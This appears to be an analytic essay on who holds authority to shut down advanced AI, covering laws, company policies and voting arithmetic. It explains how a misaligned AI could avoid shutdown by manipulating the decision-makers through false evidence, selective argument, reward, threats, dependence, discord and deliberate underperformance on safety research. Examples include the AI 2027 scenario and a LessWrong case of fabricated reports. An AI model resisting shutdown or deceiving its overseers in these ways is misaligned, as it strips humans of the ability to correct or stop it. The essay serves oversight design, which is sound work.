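# Concentrated shutdown authority as a target for manipulation by a misaligned AI

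## Who can shut down an advanced AI system today?

Shutdown authority over artificial intelligence is the recognised right to order that an AI system stop. Several parties share it. The company that trained a model can cut off access to it, a business that built a product on the model can switch the product off, and in a few countries a government can order either to do so. With ordinary software, it hardly matters who holds this authority, because a faulty program does nothing to keep itself running. It matters more with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and overseers did not intend and would reject. Such a system cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one way to do that is to manipulate whoever decides.

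How hard that would be depends on how many people decide, and how. Shutdown authority is concentrated when so few people hold it that influencing one or a handful of them settles the decision. A misaligned AI may then need to persuade, deceive or divide only those few. But if the authority is spread widely, a large group may fail to act together in time. Weighing these risks starts with knowing who holds the authority now, and as of December 2026 the answer is complicated.

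### Capacity, authority and the decision

Talk of an AI "kill switch" often conflates the means to stop a system, the right to use them, and the decision to do so. Shutdown capacity is the technical means to stop an AI system or part of it. Shutdown authority is the right to order the use of those means, and a holder is a person or body with that right. A holder must still decide to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) traces how law has handled these matters in older machinery, and its cases show that one can easily be present without the others. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend shutting down a unit, but the qualified operator in charge has the authority to order it, so an employee who spots a danger may not be a holder. In February 2026, a man was trapped at the foot of an escalator in a subway station near Boston, and he died ten days later. Everyone there was a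 holder, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee arrived.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. According to the paper, AI companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders, but nothing connects these three groups.

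Some evidence suggests that any of the three elements can be missing on its own, and that legal authority is missing most often. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In 972 of those, the system was not stopped. Somebody could have stopped it in 340 cases but did not. In 506, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or compel their use, and in 126 the technology to stop the system did not exist.

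The legal share would be smaller if Perez had not classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The pattern also reverses for systems that act on their own over many steps, where 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. Only two incidents in the whole collection involved a system resisting interruption. The record shows that a working off-switch does not guarantee that a system will be stopped, but it provides little evidence about a misaligned AI trying to prevent its own shutdown.

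### Where a running system can be halted

Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a machine into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what anyone can interrupt, at what point, how fast and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

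Stopping an escalator is easy because the button works at once, anyone may press it, the hazard is visible and judging it takes no expertise. All four conditions are difficult to meet with an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement. Perez finds that the company operating the system largely judges for itself whether the trigger for shutdown has been met, and that the system may be able to corrupt the evidence. The evidence and the choice of whose knowledge counts therefore matter as much to manipulation as the authority to shut the system down. An AI can influence the decision without speaking to the people who hold that authority if it controls what they read.

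The first dimension depends on how an agent is built. A language model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a request, and a separate program that holds the email account's password carries it out. That program is conventional software, so people can halt it in the usual ways, such as revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. The model and the program usually run on different firms' servers. Perez counts six places where someone could intervene.

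| Site | What a halt there does | Where it falls short | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued may still go through | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, substitute or reroute | Deployer (the firm using the agent) |
| The program's server | Shuts the agent's program down | Someone or something can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
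| The model's servers | Ends the model's answers to requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | Withholds the processors | Export controls govern buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts the electricity | Logs may be lost and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

Perez does not claim that the list is complete. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face added another site, the shared software repository through which the agents had been messaging one another. A halt at any of these places also does not recall payments or messages already sent.

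The model provider appears in the table twice. A company that runs its own model on servers it controls can cut off the model's output to every customer at once, which is the closest thing to a single off switch. Other firms' programs would still run, and might be able to call a different model. A provider that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses even this control because anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy.

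### What the companies have promised

The safety frameworks that developers of the most capable models have written for themselves deal mainly with whether to build or release a model. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about what competitors are doing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt further development when a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, until it has specified matching safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release when too much risk remains. Perez compared these documents and found that none provides for halting a model already running. Microsoft's older general standard covers interrupting or discontinuing a system, but does not require developers to build the means to do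 so.

A company can switch off its own servers without a framework because it owns them. In practice, this authority runs up through management to the chief executive and the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. If only the developer operates a model, those few people are the main holders of shutdown authority over it today. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to publish a named person who can say no, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They add that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

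Companies have used this authority. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Development otherwise continued. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its reward signal, and had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither step at the time. These cases are decent evidence that executives will stop work when they see a reason, at least during development. They also show that outsiders may learn of a stop only months later, and a stop that executives considered and rejected could easily stay unknown.

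### The United States has no dedicated power

No American AI law lets an official halt a running system. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI (number 14,409) sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their models before wider release, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. It gives security tasks to several officials, including the homeland security secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director, but puts none of them in charge. Also in June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not address halting a system.

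California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The reports go to an emergency services office in California and to an office within the financial regulator in New York. Perez points out that neither law authorizes these offices to interrupt the model.

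### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main attempt to fill the federal gap is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. This account uses the text that Lieu published, dated 13 July 2026, ten days before the bill's introduction. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, explained that the bill would require companies to keep the means of disabling their own models and to obey emergency orders to use them.

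Coverage depends on both the system and the company. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at prevailing American cloud prices. The company must operate the system or something that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and have earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The homeland security secretary would revise these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so coverage could change without a new vote in Congress.

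Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder, graduated measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. These include slowing the system, cutting its computing allocation, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would have to weigh whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the secretary would only have to consider the graduated measures, so the final rules could leave them out.

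The emergency power begins with a "covered incident". Any one of these would do:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without authorisation.

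Perez objects that the power applies only after an incident has happened, not when harm is imminent. This is true of the casualty and damage trigger but less so of the others, because an AI could conceal an action or tamper with a shutdown command well before it hurt anyone. The loss-of-control trigger is very broad as written. Plenty of ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents involves a goal that nobody intended, so its use would depend heavily on the secretary's judgement.

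The judgement would be the secretary's alone. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but the text does not require either to agree. After determining that an incident has occurred, the secretary may order any proportionate action, up to full shutdown. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

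A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and the chance of a hearing. For other violations, the maximum is $2 million a day. The $20 million maximum is nearly fifteen times the average daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million test, but less than a day's average revenue for one earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from its system.

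The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force during that time. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. These procedures guard against unwarranted shutdowns, but the text has nothing comparable for cases where the secretary should have ordered a shutdown and did not. The secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order but not after deciding against one, and no outsider may petition for an order. If a misaligned AI talked the secretary, or the people briefing the secretary, out of acting, there would be no decision for anyone to appeal.

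The bill may also not cover incidents that begin during testing. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu and Moran had in mind when they introduced the bill, began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that a test ends once the agents reach another company's live systems, but the bill does not settle the point. The developer is therefore the only party that clearly has the authority to shut down a model that escapes during testing.

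The bill is not law. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that on 8 October Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, joined Lieu in backing a required kill switch, and that both hoped for action between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. On 26 November Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Conditions would then be more favorable in one respect, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats have made Lieu their caucus chair. But lawmakers disagree about who should control the switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display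 rogue* (2026) quotes John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, who wants the companies that own the models to control it without any government involvement.

### Europe and Asia

European Union law goes further. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article's term is "request", but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision Perez found anywhere for halting a general-purpose model rather than a product built on it. It applies to the model's availability on the market and does not give the Commission direct control over a running system.

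The Act leaves the power to stop a system directly with private parties. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must build those systems so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the national authority. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system's use, but no public body may stop the system itself. The Act sets the order in which these parties must notify one another of a problem, sometimes with deadlines measured in days, but does not require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped running.

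According to Perez, the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so a British minister who wanted to stop a system would have to use powers under another law or ask the company. South Korea and Vietnam have more direct provisions. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless there is good cause to refuse, but the minister responsible can only recommend that companies install the shutdown function. Vietnam's law lets state agencies require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Across forty laws, standards and company policies, Perez found seven with any binding stop requirement, and only the European, Korean and Vietnamese ones apply to systems in operation.

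### Few holders, many switches

How concentrated an arrangement is depends on the number of holders and on the stop rule, meaning how many of them must agree before a shutdown happens. Everyone standing near an escalator is a holder, and any one of them can stop it. Korea's provision also requires only one holder to act, but the holders are a few dozen officials at most. The federal power in the AI Kill Switch Act would have a single holder, who would have to consult others but would not need their agreement.

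The number of people who hold shutdown authority can be misleading without knowing how many of them must agree to a shutdown. Suppose a company's five directors must all agree before it shuts a model down. An AI that wants to keep running then has to win over only one of them. If any one director could order the shutdown, the AI would have to win over all five.

Capture here means any process, honest-looking or not, that makes a holder decide as the AI would wish, whether by persuasion, deception, reward, threat or dependence. Dependence may be the hardest of these to notice. In its own policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage when AI systems do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and may also be good at obscuring evidence. Its answer is that such analyses should meet very high evidentiary standards. Perez reasonably thinks this is a poor defence against a system that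 can tamper with the evidence.

Nearly all the arrangements described above are run by default, meaning the system continues unless someone stops it. A holder who doubts the warning, or wants one more report before acting, lets the system run in the meantime. Capture therefore only has to produce a delay, which serves the AI as well as a refusal for as long as it lasts. Under stop by default, the system halts unless someone renews permission, as with proposed chips that would need periodic authorisation to keep working. The AI would then have to secure permission at every renewal.

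The authority to order a shutdown can be separate from the means to carry it out. Under the Kill Switch Act, one cabinet member would decide for the federal government, but the means of carrying out a complete halt would remain spread among a model provider, several deployers, a cloud operator, and perhaps a chip maker and a power company. The bill addresses its orders to the covered company and does not reach infrastructure firms as such. A misaligned AI could benefit from the concentrated authority by keeping that one official from giving the order, or from the scattered means by surviving an order that took effect at only some of the sites.

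Spreading the ability to shut down AI systems across many firms offers some protection, because a firm can usually cut off whatever runs on its own machines without waiting for a minister. Hugging Face's security team did so in July before it knew whose agents it was fighting. But this protection extends only to the firm's own machines. Perez gives the example of the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to try to contain it. They had most of the technical means but no authority over one another, and a participant later said that the group could not force members to do anything because they would have quit.

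## Why would a misaligned AI work on the people who decide?

A misaligned AI could survive a shutdown order by getting around the off switches, for instance by copying itself to another firm's servers. It could also try to make sure that nobody gives the order. The argument for expecting this is that a switched-off system cannot pursue its goals, so influencing the people who decide would help it, and it will try whenever the likely gain outweighs the drawbacks. Writers on the subject often say that an AI "wants" something, meaning only that it acts as if it did.

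### Why most goals favour staying on

A coffee-fetching robot doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid its off switch because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalizes the problem of building an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system, which the paper calls corrigible, would let people alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure that people could also shut down any system it built. A shutdown button works well on a simple program, but a more capable program might disable the button, physically block it, build a successor without one, or manipulate the programmers into not pressing it.

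In a model by Soares and colleagues, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent scores outcomes by one measure if they don't press the button and by another, which rewards shutting down, if they do. The agent can also take a manipulative action that makes its ordinary work go worse but lowers the chance that they press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will choose to manipulate.

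Suppose an agent values running at 1 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 0.5 chance that the official in charge will shut it down. Its expected value is 0.5. By misleading the official it can cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1, which raises its expected value to 0.9. The deception is therefore worth

(0.5 − 0.1) × (1 − 0) = 0.4

and the agent will accept any cost below 0.4 to carry it out.

If developers got the agent to value shutdown at 0.9 instead of 0, the same deception would gain it only 0.04. Soares and colleagues note that the two values have to be closer together the easier manipulation is, which is one reason to care how many people the agent would have to mislead. The risk of detection also makes lying less attractive. Suppose the official always shuts down an agent after catching it in a lie, and the chance of shutdown falls to 0.1 only if the lie goes unnoticed. The agent then gains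 from lying only if the chance of going unnoticed is more than five in nine.

Soares and colleagues examined a design meant to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate the people who can shut it down. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent is compensated with the value it would have expected if nobody had, so that it values both outcomes equally. The agent therefore gains nothing by merely changing the chance of a press. But it can still gain by changing which events lead to a press. Suppose it is waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 to it on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, an agent that foresaw people shutting it down after a result it rated highly would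 still have a reason to manipulate how those people behave.

If the reward for shutdown is too high, the agent may instead try to cause a false stop, meaning a shutdown that should not have happened, perhaps by doing harm until somebody presses the button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, and argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

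Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches similar conclusions for a wider class of agents. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, most of them ordinary requirements of consistent choice, such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed. His second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have some preference about the button. One example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference between a short run and a long one in at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

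The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Thornley shows that, under some simple assumptions, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to avoid a later shutdown. This is awkward for developers, because an impatient agent is not much use for long projects.

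### What the proofs leave open

These theorems describe what follows if an agent has certain preferences, but they don't show that real systems will have them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs much more support on this point. An AI may have several goals, and some regard for human wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on. If people urgently ask a system to stop, it also has reason to think that continuing would be disastrous, and a disaster would set back many goals. Thorstad compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

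*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which they use to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem describes what happens across most rearrangements of an agent's values, and the paper objects that this reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. The objection seems right, because training does not pick goals at random. Counting the possible goals that favour survival therefore cannot give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown.

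Thorstad's argument is weaker against an AI that is already misaligned, because such a system by definition pursues something its overseers would reject. It still has some force, since a system could have the wrong goal in one respect and obey a clear order anyway. But the argument works best once somebody has asked the AI to stop, and an AI that influences that decision acts earlier. *Human Control* (2023) separates these stages in a formal model, in which the AI first makes a decision that affects a human and then decides whether to obey the human's instruction. A system could obey every instruction it received and still have used its first decision to make sure that no shutdown order came.

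Researchers are also trying to remove the incentive through training. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's, in which agents in a simple grid game learned to have no preference between short and long runs. Such a system would have little reason to mislead anyone about shutdown. Thorstad objects that it would perform worse, because it would choose at random between a short game and a longer one even if it could collect far more coins in the longer one. Developers under commercial pressure may not want to accept worse performance, and success in a grid game is weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier model.

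### Doubt is enough

A human conspirator trying to seize power usually needs active help, such as soldiers to move and officials to sign orders, and each person who joins may reveal the plot. An AI that keeps running unless someone shuts it down only needs the person with that authority to delay. That person does not have to like the AI, trust it or agree with its goals.

Whoever holds shutdown authority has many reasons to hesitate even if the AI does nothing. Shutdown may interrupt hospitals or make a company lose its lead over a rival, and early evidence of misalignment is likely to be ambiguous. The AI only has to add to these doubts. People may also fail to stop something when nobody is trying to mislead them, as the riders who passed the trapped man on the Boston escalator did. The value of a delay depends on what the system can do with it. An extra week could be enough for a system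 designing its own replacement, though it would be worth little to a chatbot.

The AI's task is harder in one respect, because it has to avoid a complete shutdown every time the question comes up. If each review had an independent 10% chance of ending in shutdown, a shutdown by the seventh review would be more likely than not. In practice the reviews would rarely be independent, because a holder who has decided that one warning was false is likely to discount the next. Under stop by default, the AI would need active help, as the conspirator does.

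### How an AI could reach a holder

A misaligned AI could capture a holder in at least six ways, and could combine them:

- False evidence changes what the holder believes about the system. The AI might hide behaviour that would alarm people, or deliberately do poor work on research that would expose it.
- A sincere-seeming argument need not contain a single false statement. The AI can emphasise the evidence that favours keeping it on and leave out the rest.
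- Reward gives the holder something to lose from a shutdown, such as profit, political success or a promised discovery.
- Threats attach a penalty to stopping the system, such as the release of a damaging secret.
- Dependence on the AI's advice means that a shutdown would remove the adviser the holder trusts most, and the holder may even ask that adviser whether to order it.
- Discord turns holders against each other or against the people warning them, so that they cannot agree or do not listen.

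Someone who is threatened or offered a bribe knows it, and can report it or order an immediate shutdown. Selective argument and growing dependence on the AI are harder to notice because they look like the result of ordinary good advice. An AI that weighed the risk of discovery, as in the five-in-nine example, would probably prefer these less obvious methods.

Developers could train a system against each method, but Thornley doubts that this would be enough. An agent penalised for blocking the shutdown button may learn to avoid that method but not manipulation in general. It could then find a method its trainers had not thought of, such as making a promise or enlisting another agent. Even a general aversion to manipulation might be too weak if the agent later saw an unusually large gain from staying on. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either failure.

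### One ruler or many institutions

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the best-known case that an AI would look for a lone decision-maker. He argues that science fiction has neglected dictatorships. In a passage that Newwz Space reposted, he writes that dictators are probably the "weakest spot" in humanity's defences, and suggests that an AI could seize power most easily by winning the favour of a ruler like Tiberius, the suspicious Roman emperor. CleanTechnica (2024) describes the related danger that a paranoid dictator might give a fallible AI unlimited power, even over nuclear strikes.

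Harari thinks democracies are better protected. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups.

This is a good argument about an AI trying to take power, but it applies less well to shutdown. The institutions on Harari's list mostly work by blocking what a president does. They have fewer ways to respond when an official does nothing, and a system that runs by default will keep running if nobody acts. A democracy can also concentrate the shutdown decision as much as a dictatorship does. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give the federal decision to one cabinet secretary. Still, journalists and legislators can embarrass an official for failing to act, which a dictator's subjects usually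 cannot do.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines such a decision going to a small committee. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on a misaligned system called Agent-4, which runs its cybersecurity. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not resist shutdown, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. Agent-4 does most of its work well, but it deliberately underperforms on the small share of safety research that might expose it and on research that would lead to its replacement.

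An older model and some tests of Agent-4's internal activity produce warning signs but no proof. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' concerns, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

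The scenario splits at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of the company and the government and eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way and cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that OpenBrain then learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The writers based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, then based the slowdown ending on what they considered the most likely route from the same point to a future in which humans keep control.

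A scenario cannot show how likely any of this is, but this one describes a plausible way for a small group to fail to order a shutdown that should have happened, without a bribe, a threat or even a conversation with the AI. Agent-4 has helped keep the evidence weak, and commercial and military rivalry makes weak evidence seem a poor reason to stop. The slowdown ending is harder to believe in one respect, because the committee has to prepare its move without alerting the system that guards the company's computers.

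### An adviser with unusual reach

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical case in which the AI does speak to the decision-maker, a busy politician. The AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. It fabricates a think-tank report that supports the claim, along with some of the angry emails that arrive from constituents. The chief of staff also mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI offers only the weakest counterarguments. The politician trusts the AI because the last time they ignored its warning, about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

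The post does not apply the story to shutdown, but if the discredited adviser had been urging a shutdown, the AI would have removed the warning without having to defend itself. The story relies on strong assumptions: the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely, training has failed to make it honest, and nobody has put safeguards in place. Even then, the author expects the AI to persuade people only of things slightly outside normal opinion.

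One commenter objected that leaders have always had untrustworthy advisers. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring political biases to their work, and this has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected AI advice to cause similar problems, unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to their advisers on almost everything. The commenter also doubted that developers would let their systems say whatever they liked about the biggest questions, including whether AIs are misaligned.

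The author replied that human advisers have done limited damage because they have found it difficult to influence many decision-makers, and because leaders have still done most of the thinking about whether to believe them. A very capable AI could advise many officials and shape what each of them knew by summarising their documents and conversations. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to a system that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem.

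The commenter's comparison with human advisers seems about right for AI systems that leaders consult occasionally and check against other sources. It is less reassuring when one person holds the authority, because an adviser with limited reach can still sway the decision by persuading that person. The remaining protection is that person's judgement, which will not help much if the AI has prepared everything they read about the system. If they also hear from people who examined the system without its help, they are in roughly the position that leaders have always been in with human advisers.

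## Is one decision-maker easier to capture than five?

It depends on how many people must agree to a shutdown. As with the five company directors, a group is harder to capture than one person if any member can order a shutdown. It is easier to capture if all must agree, because the AI then needs to capture only one member and can choose whoever is easiest to manipulate. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post about a meeting with officials at Britain's Foreign Office, discusses six properties that make an AI system hard to switch off, but mostly leaves open who "we" are and how we would agree to do it.

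Simple arithmetic shows how much the rule matters. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody knows how often an AI could capture a cabinet secretary or a chief executive. They allow a comparison between rules but not an estimate of how large the danger is.

### Missed stops

A missed stop is a shutdown that should have happened and did not. Suppose a system ought to stop, and at least k of its n holders must agree before it does. The AI captures each holder with probability p, independently of the others, and every holder who resists votes for shutdown. The group misses the stop if fewer than k holders resist, which means that the AI has captured at least n − k + 1 of them. The chance that it captures exactly j holders is

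C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Adding this up for every j from n − k + 1 to n gives the chance of a missed stop.

Take p = 0.2. A lone holder misses the stop 20% of the time. If any one of five may order it, the AI must capture all five, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If three of five must agree, the AI needs at least three of them:

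0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.0579

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of capturing any one decision-maker, independently of the others. A lone holder of shutdown authority would then miss 20% of necessary stops. With five holders, the chance of a missed stop depends on how many must agree to a shutdown. If any one of them can order it, the AI must capture all five, and the chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If a majority must agree, the AI must capture at least three, and the chance is 5.8%. If all five must agree, capturing one is enough, and the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Depending on the rule, the same five people can miss about 600 times fewer stops than a lone holder or more than three times as many.

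Now suppose the AI is much more persuasive and p is 0.7. A lone holder fails to order the shutdown 70% of the time, and a group of five in which any member may act alone fails 17% of the time. But a committee of five that decides by majority fails 84% of the time, which is worse than having one person decide.

This happens because majority voting exaggerates whatever tendency the members already have. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) explains that as a panel of independent advisers grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each adviser is right more often than chance (Condorcet's jury theorem), and almost certain to be wrong if each is wrong more often than not. Enlarging the committee from five to eleven cuts missed stops from 5.8% to 1.2% when p is 0.2, but raises them from 84% to 92% when p is 0.7.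 A majority committee therefore protects only while each member is more likely than not to resist, and nobody would know beforehand whether that was the case.

Unanimity is hard to reach even for a capable group. With p at 0.2, the five holders would all vote the same way only about a third of the time. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that in a panel of twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two members dissent about 61% of the time. If a system runs until everyone agrees to stop it, ordinary disagreement among competent people can keep it running.

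### The price in false stops

Letting any one of five people stop the system looks best so far, but it also makes false stops more common. Suppose the system is safe, and each holder independently and wrongly wants to stop it 5% of the time. A lone holder then causes a false stop 5% of the time. With five people who can each act alone, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If a majority of the five must agree, it is about 0.1%.

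| Stop rule | Missed stop, p = 0.2 | Missed stop, p = 0.7 | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 17% | 23% |
| Two of five | 0.7% | 53% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 26% | 97% | under 0.01% |
| All five | 67% | 99.8% | under 0.01% |

Letting any two of five members order a shutdown does better than relying on a lone holder in every column. It leads to fewer missed stops unless the AI's chance of capturing each member is above about 87%.

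False stops quickly become more common as more people gain the power to act alone. If thirty agency heads held South Korea's emergency power and each, independently, wrongly wanted to use it 5% of the time, at least one would stop a safe system in 79% of reviews. The law's limits on that power should keep the real figure far lower. Still, false stops can lead to missed ones, because a public that has lived through several will probably tolerate the next one less.

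Economists have studied the same trade-off in business decisions. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead once any one person approves it, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. If the project is a shutdown order, a polyarchy lets any one person with shutdown authority stop the system, and a hierarchy requires all of them to agree. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy, so it misses fewer necessary shutdowns but orders more unnecessary ones.

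If two reviewers each approve a given project with probability x, its chance of approval differs between the two systems by 2x(1 − x). This is the chance that the reviewers disagree, so choosing between the systems means deciding what should happen when they do. In the 1985 version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz add that the results mirror each other if people vote to block projects instead of approving them. If five people must all sign before a system may keep running, any one of them can therefore stop it.

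*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees with any threshold. The best threshold depends on how reliable the members are, how often a good project comes up, and how much harm each kind of error does. The paper's condition for the best threshold can serve as a rough guide to shutdown. If one review in a hundred concerns a system that ought to stop, and each of five holders has the error rates above with p at 0.2, three of five is the best rule when a missed stop is between about half and 41 times as harmful as a false one. Two of five is best between 41 and roughly 3,150 times, and any one of five is best beyond that.

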